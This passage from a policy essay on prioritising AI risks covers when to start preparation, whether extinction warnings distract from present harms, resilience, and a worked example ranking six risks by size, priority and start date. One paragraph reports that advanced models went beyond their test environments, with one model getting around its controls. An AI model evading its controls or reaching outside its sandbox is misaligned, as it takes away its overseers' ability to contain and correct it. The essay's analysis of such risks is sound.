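He also doubted that it was hard to be more than 90 per cent confident. He suggested that people before the industrial revolution might reasonably have predicted that humanity would be far more able to think about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon. Ord accepted the point about designing work for the right situation, but still thought that few topics would pass 90 per cent. Outsiders might lack access to the best AI tools, engineering abilities might improve much faster than philosophical ones, and people might need an answer years early so that the idea had time to spread.

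Ord's argument is stronger on most practical questions. The Moon example shows that more thinking capacity will probably exist, but a government also needs the right people to apply it to the right question before a deadline. The case for waiting is much stronger for galaxies than for coups, since nobody will divide up galaxies for a long time. Ord also expects the help to arrive later than some people do. In July, he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin (2026) that self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away. If he is right, the early period will be long, and many questions that now seem to belong to a later period will come up during it.

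### Preparation that research can't replace

Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would not speed up every kind of preparation. One commenter on the essay pointed out that strategy is almost purely intellectual work, while other tasks, such as monitoring and defences against biological threats, have unavoidable delays. In the equipment order above, a hundred times as many researchers might shorten the team's 3 months to a day, but the manufacturers would still need most of their 33 months.

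Politics also causes delays. New York's amended law on advanced AI takes effect nine months after the governor signed it, and legislators spent much longer writing it. Building a coalition or persuading the public can take years. People may also not want to leave political judgements to AI advisers, and the essay itself warns against assuming that everyone will quickly defer to them.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues more broadly against leaving everything until later. It criticises the view that the future depends only on whether people align AI, after which AI will solve the remaining problems. Some decisions, such as who may claim resources in space or what rights digital beings have, could come up quickly and be hard to reverse, so AI advice that arrives afterwards would be of little use.

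Doing some of the work now may also improve later research. Another commenter compared this to hiring, where an employer who knows how to do a job well can more easily recognise a good candidate. Researchers who had worked on AI welfare themselves would be better at judging whether an AI system's analysis of it was sound. That is a good reason to do a little work on a topic that can otherwise wait, though it doesn't justify trying to finish it.

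### When the date of a risk is uncertain

The debate about timing is older than today's AI systems. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), argued that the same hour of work can have very different value depending on when someone does it. He identified one effect that favours waiting and four that favour starting early:

| Effect | What it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
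| Nearsightedness | Later work | People can see a threat more clearly when it is close |
| Course setting | Earlier work | A change of direction has more time to pay off |
| Self-improvement | Earlier work | People can use new skills or influence for longer |
| Growth | Earlier work | Early recruits or investments can produce more work later |
| Serial depth | Earlier work | Some stages can't begin until others are complete |

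Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because it might address the wrong risk or duplicate work that others would do anyway. Work that produced growth or a better direction might be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended concentrating on direction, skills and growth for about a decade, then moving towards research on specific risks. That decade ended in 2024, so by his reasoning the balance should now have shifted towards direct work, especially on AI. Experts surveyed around the time he wrote expected a roughly even chance of human-level systems by 2040.

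In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt (2015) added a reason to do direct work early. Only people working now can reduce a risk that arrives soon, whereas many others will have had time to work on a risk that arrives decades later, so one more year of effort makes less difference to the later risk.

His first model compared safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at its arrival 20 to 70 years away ("later"). It multiplies three ratios:

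value of soon work ÷ value of later work = likelihood × relevance × scarcity

Likelihood is how probable the soon scenario is compared with the later one. Relevance is how well today's researchers can target each problem. Scarcity is how much more total work the later problem would receive. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues, whose medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

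Work on the soon scenario was therefore about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely. A second model assumed that work today attracts more work in future. Effort on the later problem has longer to multiply, so the soon scenario's scarcity advantage largely disappears. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already had, and the median estimate was three times as much for the later problem. Multiplying the soon scenario's relative likelihood by this ratio gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which made work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable.

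Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the models and rightly treated the numbers as crude. Combining all the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and combining all the highest gives 153, so either kind of work could be the better choice by a wide margin. The model's structure is still useful because it shows that a risk can deserve attention first without being the most likely or the largest. Concern for reputation may push people away from less likely risks. Cotton-Barratt noted that it is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on a scenario that will probably look foolish afterwards.

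It no longer looks so unlikely that transformative AI will arrive soon. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2038, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He argues against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't clear until the events are happening, when only the bluntest responses remain.

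Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to hedge against transformative AI arriving early. But he worries that people who already specialise in AI risk may be neglecting slower projects, such as founding a research field or writing a book. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five. A book that takes five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have if transformative AI were certain not to arrive first. He guesses that when a person's best option takes 5 to 10 years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance of being too late.

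A risk's priority depends on the chance that it will arrive before others have prepared for it, not only on how soon it is expected. A planner therefore needs a range of dates rather than a single forecast. Different organisations can then prepare for different parts of the range.

### Does social upheaval come first?

Samuel Hammond's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) proposed a definite order of events. Hammond argued that the main danger was that AI would destabilise society, and possibly cause states to collapse, by squeezing thousands of years of economic change into a couple of months. AI would not have to be superhuman to do this. Once it was better than every human expert, companies could copy it to create billions of artificial workers.

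Hammond cited a standard model of economic growth in which doubling both labour and capital doubles output. The upheaval caused by AI would weaken the institutions that people rely on to manage every other AI risk, and it would be well under way before anyone built superintelligence. If humanity mishandled superintelligence, it would probably be because it had already mishandled weaker systems. A government that accepts this argument should begin by strengthening courts, welfare systems and public administration.

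The model supports sudden upheaval less than it seems to. Hammond acknowledges that capital would limit growth. If capital earns a third of national income, as economists often assume, doubling the workforce without adding machines or buildings raises output by only about 59 per cent (2^⅔ = 1.59). Companies need time to build power stations and chip factories, so billions of artificial workers could not transform the whole economy in two months.

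Events since 2023 only partly fit the claim. AI has spread widely. In a 2026 McKinsey survey across 97 countries, cited by Qiao and colleagues, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. There are also signs of disruption. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. But the bank could not separate AI's effect from other causes, such as changes in how companies hire, and the loss of these jobs is far less severe than the collapse of a state.

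The number of AI incidents and hazards reported in the media has also grown. A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recorded about 2,700 in 2024, 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. These figures partly reflect how much journalists write about AI, so they don't show that harm grew at the same rate.

Early signs of loss of control have appeared before any upheaval. Qiao and colleagues describe cases in which advanced models went beyond their test environments and affected real systems. OpenAI's model got around its controls, while Anthropic's models reached outside systems because their tests were badly configured. These cases show that people may have to deal with loss of control and economic disruption at the same time. However, none of the models took over anything important, and the cases don't show that superintelligence will come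 before social collapse.

The order could even reverse. Ord suggests that if transformative AI came within two years, the most likely scenario would be a company recklessly letting AI improve itself. That could happen inside a few data centres while most of the economy still looked normal. Hammond's argument therefore supports strengthening institutions early, since they would help in either case, but it gives little reason to delay work on controlling AI.

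### Sorting by urgency and consequences

The scheme that Qiao and colleagues published in November 2026 assigns one of four responses based on how urgent a situation is and how serious its consequences could be, rather than ranking all risks in a single list. Urgency depends on how often harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. Seriousness depends on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

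| | Limited consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Rapid response | Pre-deployment safeguards |
| **Less urgent** | Routine management | Long-term monitoring |

Rapid response suits harms such as voice-cloning fraud, where each incident does limited damage but criminals can repeat it quickly. Platforms and banks would share reports, warn likely victims and help people who had already lost money.

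Long-term monitoring is for effects that build up slowly, such as changes in employment or education. In one experiment that Qiao and colleagues cite, nearly 1,000 secondary school students practised mathematics. Those with an AI tutor that could give them answers did better during practice, but after losing access to it they scored about 17 per cent lower in examinations than students who had never used AI. A school would need to monitor examination results as well as practice results to notice this problem and change how students used the tool.

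Pre-deployment safeguards are for dangers that could spread widely and be hard to reverse. Developers would test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, restrict or postpone the release if necessary, and keep ways to shut the model down or return to an earlier version. Qiao and colleagues particularly emphasize these safeguards for advances that could lead to superintelligence. Everything else gets routine management, such as human review and user feedback. A sharp rise in use, a move into a high-stakes setting or a cluster of similar incidents would prompt a new assessment.

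The scheme's main advantage is that the four responses can run at once. A bank can block fraudulent payments while a developer tests its next model. The scheme also classifies situations rather than whole categories of risk, so a cyberattack on one shop can get a different response from one on a national power grid. A situation can move to another box as AI or the defences against it improve.

Its boundaries are vague, however, because Qiao and colleagues set no numerical cut-offs and their definition of urgency combines factors that can conflict. An engineered pandemic seems less urgent because it is not happening now, but it could spread quickly and leave little time to act. Officials could reasonably choose either long-term monitoring or pre-deployment safeguards for it.

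Long lead times cause a more serious problem. If officials thought the pandemic was several years away and chose long-term monitoring, they might not order protective equipment until the threat was obvious. In the earlier example, they had to begin by month 2 to meet a deadline in month 38. The scheme would handle such cases better if it based urgency on the latest date preparation could start, calculated from an early but plausible date for the danger.

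Monitoring also needs a plan for acting on the results. Judging by the Korean data, employment could fall for years while officials argue about the cause. Before collecting the figures, a government could agree to fund retraining if employment in the most exposed occupations falls by a set amount, even if nobody has yet proved that AI is responsible.

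## Whether attention to large risks takes it away from smaller ones

A government can run several responses at once only if they don't compete for the same staff, money and political attention. Some critics of the debate about AI and extinction think they do compete, and that focusing on the largest risk is taking attention away from harms that are already happening.

### The charge against extinction warnings

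The complaint that large AI risks distract from smaller ones is older than ChatGPT. *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* quotes at length the economist Daron Acemoglu, who told readers to fear what AI already is and to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". The complaint became much more common in 2023. On 30 May that year, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and the heads of AI companies signed it.

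Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They argued that a person with AI's help could probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and do it sooner. They added that if the company leaders believed their current or next systems might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. Instead, the leaders were proposing regulations that would strengthen their own position.

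In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that making extinction a global priority would take effort away from addressing surveillance, biased decisions, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on workers. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose between them. People also take cues from one another about what to worry about, so public attention gathers on a few topics. Richards and colleagues compared extinction from AI to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but gets little funding because it is so improbable. They wanted research on extinction to continue, but with lower priority than problems such as climate change and nuclear war.

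Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder version of the charge in an interview with Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. He thinks people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but fears they will be unable to discuss anything else, including how to encourage companies to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them, and how to get the benefits of AI in teaching and health care. Unlike Richards and colleagues' argument, Mollick's doesn't depend on a rogue AI being very unlikely to cause extinction, because even a serious risk could take up more attention than is useful.

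### The opposite worry

Some people who fear extinction think attention to smaller risks takes it away from large ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a 2025 blog post, contends that campaigns about AI ethics have made "safety" a suspect word in the US administration and among many members of Congress, so officials who might have listened to arguments about extinction are harder to reach. A commenter on the post adds that people who see bias or job losses as the real problem may draw money and talent away from research on controlling AI, and may accept a dangerous system as long as it lacks the fault they were looking for. These claims are impressions of Washington and of the field, not backed by data.

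Attention to present harms may also lead people to care about larger risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) find that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect extinction to their own lives. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, a campaigner who cares most about extinction might win more support by starting with these harms.

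### Whether anyone needs a common ranking

A third view is that different bodies can work on different risks at once without agreeing on which matters most. A labour ministry can prepare for job losses while a laboratory tests models for knowledge of weapons. Neither could easily do the other's job, so ranking the two risks would not change what either does.

Agreement would be hard to get anyway. When the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues chose their three top concerns, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only about twice as many votes as random choice would have given it. Overreliance on AI came eighth in votes, though it ranked 20th by severity.

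The third view is right about specialists, but somebody usually decides how much money the specialists get. A finance ministry, a large foundation or a parliamentary committee with time for two AI bills has to compare risks, whether or not it publishes a ranking. But it doesn't need to rank all 24 risks, only to compare the projects competing for its own money or time by what each would achieve.

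### The distraction argument, premise by premise

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out a formal argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the harms AI causes today. The first premise is that such talk has four effects, and the second is that, if it has those effects, it distracts from present harms. The argument is valid, so any dispute has to be about whether the premises are true. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, so the team is not entirely neutral.

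For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues consider whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Their main objections are these:

| Claimed effect | Objection |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment in AI | Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply |
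| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Executives were already powerful, and industries such as tobacco have usually played risks down |
| Companies steer the debate towards future risks | Companies also respond to present faults, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures |
| Politicians write laws for future AI | In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

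The last objection is out of date, because politicians clearly do legislate for future dangers now. California enacted its catastrophic-risk law, Senate Bill 53, a year after that veto, and New York followed. But these laws don't show that politicians passed fewer laws on deepfakes or biased hiring as a result.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which holds only if attention is close to fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature passes ten AI laws a year, eight on present harms and two on catastrophes. Warnings about extinction then raise the number on catastrophes to five. If the legislature can't pass more than ten laws, those on present harms fall from eight to five. But the same warnings might make legislators more interested in AI generally. If they now pass 14 laws, with five still on catastrophes, nine are on present harms. That is one more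 than before, even though the share on present harms has fallen from 80 to 64 per cent. A fall in that share is therefore weak evidence that the warnings have distracted legislators from present harms.

*When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, a 2021 blog post, considers the claim that the public has a limited amount of interest in AI, and tests it by making the same argument about other pairs of causes. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that attention is always fixed, and conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. But Richards and colleagues start from the assumption that capacity is limited. The formal version of the argument doesn't state this assumption as a premise, so refuting the four effects does not refute it. The assumption is surely true of some resources, such as a committee's hours before an election, and false of others,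 such as newspaper readers' total interest in AI.

Even where attention does shift from smaller risks to larger ones, the shift may be justified. A committee that spends an hour on extinction instead of deepfakes may be using its time well if AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction this century, but is probably wasting it if the chance is one in a billion. Calling the shift a distraction assumes that extinction is too unlikely to justify it, and much of the disagreement is about how likely extinction is.

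A warning can be true even if it serves the company that issues it. Suspicion about companies' motives also applies to both sides. Agüera y Arcas is a vice-president at Google, and Nick Clegg made a similar case against speculation about the future when he was Meta's president of global affairs. Examining the rules a company proposes is more useful than questioning its motives. A requirement to buy a $5 million licence for every new model, for example, would hardly affect a large developer but might force a start-up to close.

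### What headlines do to people's worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), reports the best direct test of distraction. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 people in the US, 3,000 split equally between the US and UK, and 4,800 in the US. In each experiment, one group saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, a second saw five about its immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a fourth saw none. Participants then rated what outcomes AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

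Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The distraction argument predicts that concern about immediate harms should fall. The same headlines changed the ratings of those harms as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
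|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the labels in the table follow their corrected figures. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact is the only sign of distraction, and it just misses significance after correction (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Its reported p-value implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. But the two experiments differed, since half the participants in the earlier one were British and each participant in it rated only one statement of each kind.

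Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated their impact about the same. That is odd if existential harm includes everyone dying, and it suggests that a planner can learn very little from a ten-point scale about how large a harm is.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* calls the study "rather definitive". The study is good evidence about individual opinions over the length of a survey. But five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and rating scales let people be very worried about everything, while a legislator has to choose. A commenter on the post also points out that the finding can't be assumed to hold in reverse, so concern about present harms might still reduce concern about extinction.

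Responding to the study, Arvind Narayanan, one of the three people who wrote the 2023 reply to the extinction statement, said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction. In remarks quoted in the post, he says he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thinks that neither individuals nor the campaigning groups that influence policy have been distracted. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics groups have often benefited from each other's work, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

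Others think the question about institutions is still open. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against a simple distracting effect on individuals. But it also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

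### What happened to policy and money

Interest in extinction rose sharply in the spring of 2023, so that year offers a rough test of whether it drew institutions away from smaller risks. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency. The UK's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction argument better, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to bias and misinformation.

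Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" went up after that spring. Around the same time, several prominent critics of extinction warnings, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster. In a simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk is associated with a fall of 0.3 in interest in copyright and a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects are too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The model can't rule out a common cause, such as a news story that made people search for both subjects.

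Funding for work on present harms didn't stop either. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made major grants to groups doing this work in 2023, and in November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for it. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of this funding before the spring.

Environmental policy offers a comparison over a longer period. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and a campaigner against it might resent the attention that climate change receives. Yet rich countries largely began to control air pollution before they addressed climate change, and its share of deaths worldwide has fallen over the past three decades. It might have fallen faster if climate change had received less attention, but nobody can test this.

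All the evidence from 2023 has the same problem. It shows that work on present harms continued, but not how much more there would have been without the warnings. Neither these data nor Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measure how legislators divided their time in 2026, or how governments and companies divided their research budgets. A better test would count hearing hours, bills, staff and grants for each kind of risk, then compare legislatures where extinction became a prominent issue with similar ones where it didn't. A fall in the total hours spent on present harms would be much stronger evidence of lost attention than a fall in their share.

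### Measures that reduce several risks at once

Large and small risks compete less for attention when one measure reduces both. Better computer security protects a hospital against both a criminal who wants a ransom and an AI-run attack on a whole region. The need for such security is growing. AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than people are learning to guard against the risks, according to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026).

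Incident reporting can also cover risks of every size, but only if the threshold for a report is low. A system that accepts only near-catastrophes will miss thousands of voice-cloning frauds, and with them an early warning that criminals have found a new technique. Testing before release is harder to share across risks, because a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons won't find bias in a hiring tool. The two tests can still share access to the model, the staff who run them and the rule that a developer must wait for the results.

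In general, measures are easiest to share between risks that follow the same pathway, such as minor and major cyberattacks. Fixing a biased lending algorithm does little to prevent a pandemic. Reducing present harms may still help indirectly, since *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that these harms can make existential risks worse, but the benefit is difficult to estimate.

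Sorting risks by size can lead offices to undervalue measures that reduce both large and small ones. Suppose one office handles large risks and another handles small ones, each with $10 million. Securing hospitals would cost $10 million and remove 3 units of expected harm from major attacks and 3 from everyday ransom demands. Each office could instead spend its $10 million on a specialised project that would remove 4 units from its own risks. If each office counts only its own risks, both choose the specialised project and remove 8 units in total. If they pool their money, they can secure the hospitals and fund one specialised project, which removes 10. Separate bodies can manage without a common ranking, but they need to tell one another about projects that would reduce both kinds of risk.

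### When measures conflict

Some measures reduce one risk and increase another. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on releasing AI models for anyone to download, which make sense as a precaution against an AI that spreads beyond human control but could make AI less transparent and help a few companies become monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction argument, concede a smaller conflict over money. Someone worried about present harms might want developers to remove bias and toxic material from training data, a step that someone worried about extinction might consider ineffective.

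*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that the most serious conflicts are between different large risks, and that measures against everyday harms mostly either reduce the risk of extinction or don't affect it. Restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, for instance, might keep it from terrorists but give those companies dangerous power. Sorting risks by size would not reveal this conflict, because both risks are large. An analyst should therefore record which other risks each measure would make worse, and subtract that harm from its benefit.

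### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broad range of defences, only one of which is making AI systems pursue the right goals. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, the most neglected of these and think it should become central. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they think defences that depend on keeping those models away from attackers will not be enough.

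Kapoor and Narayanan give the fuller argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Restricting the best models gains little time, because models that anyone can download are only months behind. Governments would need steadily harsher controls to gain more time, and a single discovery that made models cheaper to train could make those controls ineffective. Restrictions also take useful tools from people who have done nothing wrong.

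Resilience puts defences in many places instead. Against cyberattacks, Kapoor and Narayanan propose using AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and paying outside experts who report flaws. Against biological attacks, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI, and many of them work against attacks of any size. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the internet also gave attackers new powers, and that much of the damage was eventually contained by better software and faster repairs rather than by limits on owning computers. They admit that the change was painful and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites.

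This argument is persuasive for cyberattacks, where victims can usually recover and learn from one attack before the next. It is weaker for engineered pandemics, because one failure could kill millions, though screening DNA orders would still be worthwhile. It is weakest for loss of control, because the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is about people misusing AI, and a society can't recover from extinction or an irreversible AI takeover. For those risks, resilience can add obstacles and give people more time, but someone still has to work on controlling the AI systems.

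Resilience also requires a lot from government. A president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies, but protecting thousands of hospitals and schools takes legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government is bad at all three, which helps explain why restrictions look attractive. A serious resilience programme would therefore use a lot of the legislative time that Richards and colleagues worry about, although much of that time would go to defences against harms that are already happening.

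## A worked classification, and how to check and revise it

The example below applies all these steps to six problems, from first estimates to the order in which to work on them. It covers the harm that AI adds worldwide between 2027 and 2031 to people alive now. The numbers are illustrative. Some start from published estimates, and the rest are guesses that a real planner would need to replace.

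| Problem | Likelihood (low, central, high) | Severity (low, central, high) | Central expected harm | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled fraud | Certain | $20bn, $70bn, $300bn | $70bn | Medium |
| Biased automated decisions | Certain | $0.5bn, $5bn, $100bn | $5bn | Medium |
| Job loss | 2%, 10%, 50% | $50bn, $300bn, $2,000bn | $30bn | Medium |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | 2%, 10%, 40% | $2bn, $30bn, $500bn | $3bn | Medium |
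| AI-assisted pandemic | 0.01%, 0.3%, 5% | 500,000, 20 million, 200 million deaths | 60,000 deaths | Medium, marked |
| Loss of control over advanced AI | 0.01%, 0.2%, 5% | 10 million, 2 billion, 8.2 billion deaths | 4 million deaths | Large, marked |

Each problem's size is based on its expected harm, using the cut-offs proposed earlier. Medium problems start at 100 deaths or $100 million, and large problems exceed 1 million deaths or $100 billion. Marked problems have at least a one-in-10,000 chance of killing more than a million people.

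### Where the estimates come from

Fraud and biased decisions are already happening, so only their severity is uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect US losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2031 to be $24 billion higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. If that gap grows in equal steps from zero in 2026, the extra losses add up to $72 billion over five years. This total overstates the harm because rapid progress is far from certain, but it also leaves out unreported losses and losses in other countries. The central estimate is $70 billion, on the assumption that these two errors roughly cancel.

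The high estimate for biased decisions comes from the Delphi expert who doubted that discrimination by AI could cost less than $20 billion a year. The central estimate is a guess. Counting only money leaves out violations of people's rights, which a planner should rate separately.

Job loss here means a wave of redundancies that would cost 20 million workers $15,000 each, on the central estimate. The panel surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave inequality and unemployment an 11 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, assuming some mitigation, and the likelihood used here is close to that.

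The estimate for cyberattacks starts from the roughly 16 per cent chance, by 2031, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Not every such event would be an attack on infrastructure, so the central estimate of likelihood is lower, at 10 per cent. An event could also meet the threshold through deaths alone, so the central estimate of damage is well below $100 billion.

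If rapid AI progress has a 30 per cent chance, the institute's forecasts for slow and rapid progress combine to a 0.36 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. That figure covers every way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so the estimate for loss of control alone is lower, at 0.2 per cent. The high estimate is larger because the Delphi panel was more worried. On average, its members put the chance of a catastrophe from AI misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals people didn't intend, at about 17 per cent under business as usual and 9 per cent with mitigations. A catastrophe in that survey could be a financial loss without any deaths, so a reasonable high estimate for mass death is below those averages, at 5 per cent.

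The pandemic's classification has the weakest basis. Its likelihood of 0.3 per cent is a guess, because the Delphi panel rated biological weapons together with cyberattacks and other weapons, and the forecast above covers only disasters that kill hundreds of millions.

### Which classes hold and which flip

Two changes test the result. The first lowers the cut-off for "large" tenfold, to 100,000 deaths or $10 billion. The second keeps the original cut-offs but classifies each problem by its central severity estimate alone. The last column combines each problem's low estimates, and then its high ones.

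| Problem | Original | Lower cut-off | Severity alone | All low to all high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Medium | **Large** | Medium | Medium to large |
| Biased decisions | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Job loss | Medium | **Large** | **Large** | Medium to large |
| Cyberattacks | Medium | Medium | Medium | Small to large |
| Pandemic | Medium | Medium | **Large** | Small to large |
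| Loss of control | Large | Large | Large | Medium to large |

Loss of control, biased decisions and cyberattacks stay in the same class in both tests. Fraud changes class only when the cut-off changes, the pandemic changes only when the combining rule changes, and job loss changes in both tests. Under the three-by-three risk matrix described earlier, the pandemic and loss of control would both be small, below fraud, because their likelihoods are under 1 per cent.

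Better estimates are most likely to change a risk's class when it is near a cut-off. Fraud would be large if its cost were 43 per cent higher, so a year of good crime data could settle its class. The pandemic's expected harm would have to be about 17 times higher for it to be large, so its class depends much more on whether the planner counts likelihood at all. Loss of control would drop to medium if its likelihood were below 0.05 per cent, and some superforecasters might well put it lower than that.

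The last column exaggerates the uncertainty. If the true likelihood has a one in ten chance of exceeding its high estimate, and the true severity has an independent one in ten chance of exceeding its own, both will do so only one time in 100. Still, the cyberattack row's central estimate could be wrong by a factor of 50 in either direction, even though its class stayed the same in both tests because that estimate is far from any cut-off. Publishing "medium" without the range would make the class look much more certain than it is.

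### A priority list and a sequence

Ranking the problems in one list requires a dollar value for a death. This example uses $10 million, which is between the $1 million implied by the Delphi scale's "severe" level and the $20 million implied by the California and New York laws. The pandemic's 60,000 expected deaths are then equivalent to $600 billion, over eight times the harm from fraud, although both problems are classed as medium. The cut-offs are at fault because they equate a million deaths with only $100 billion. At $10 million a death, the large class should start at 10,000 deaths, which would include the pandemic.

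The next table adds tractability, as the share of each problem that another $10 million would remove, and a deadline for starting work.

| Problem | Expected harm | Share removed | Harm prevented | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | $40,000bn | 0.01% | $4bn | June 2027 |
| Pandemic | $600bn | 1% | $6bn | March 2027 |
| Fraud | $70bn | 1% | $700m | None; harm is occurring |
| Job loss | $30bn | 0.1% | $30m | June 2028 |
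| Biased decisions | $5bn | 2% | $100m | None; harm is occurring |
| Cyberattacks | $3bn | 5% | $150m | December 2026 |

All the shares are invented, and those for fraud and loss of control come from the earlier example of a funder with $10 million. The Delphi survey is of little help here. With mitigations, the panel's estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell by 43 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and by 47 per cent for misalignment, so the experts seemed to consider the two about equally tractable, although higher estimates also had more room to fall.

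The planner finds each deadline by counting back from an early but plausible date for the danger. In *Cyber chief*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in late 2026 of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. If replacing old systems takes two years, work has to start immediately. Protective equipment that might be needed by March 2030 and takes 36 months to arrive has to be ordered by March 2027. For loss of control, the project is an independent testing programme that takes 18 months to build and should be running by the end of 2028. For job loss, it is an agreement on when to fund retraining, which takes a year to negotiate and should be in place by mid-2029.

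| Rank | By size | By priority | By start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of control | Pandemic | Cyberattacks |
| 2 | Pandemic | Loss of control | Pandemic |
| 3 | Fraud | Fraud | Loss of control |
| 4 | Job loss | Cyberattacks | Fraud |
| 5 | Biased decisions | Biased decisions | Biased decisions |
| 6 | Cyberattacks | Job loss | Job loss |

Cyberattacks are the smallest of the six risks by expected harm, but they rank fourth by priority because $10 million removes a larger share of that harm. They come first in the sequence because the work can't wait. Job loss falls from fourth by size to last by priority because $10 million achieves very little against it.

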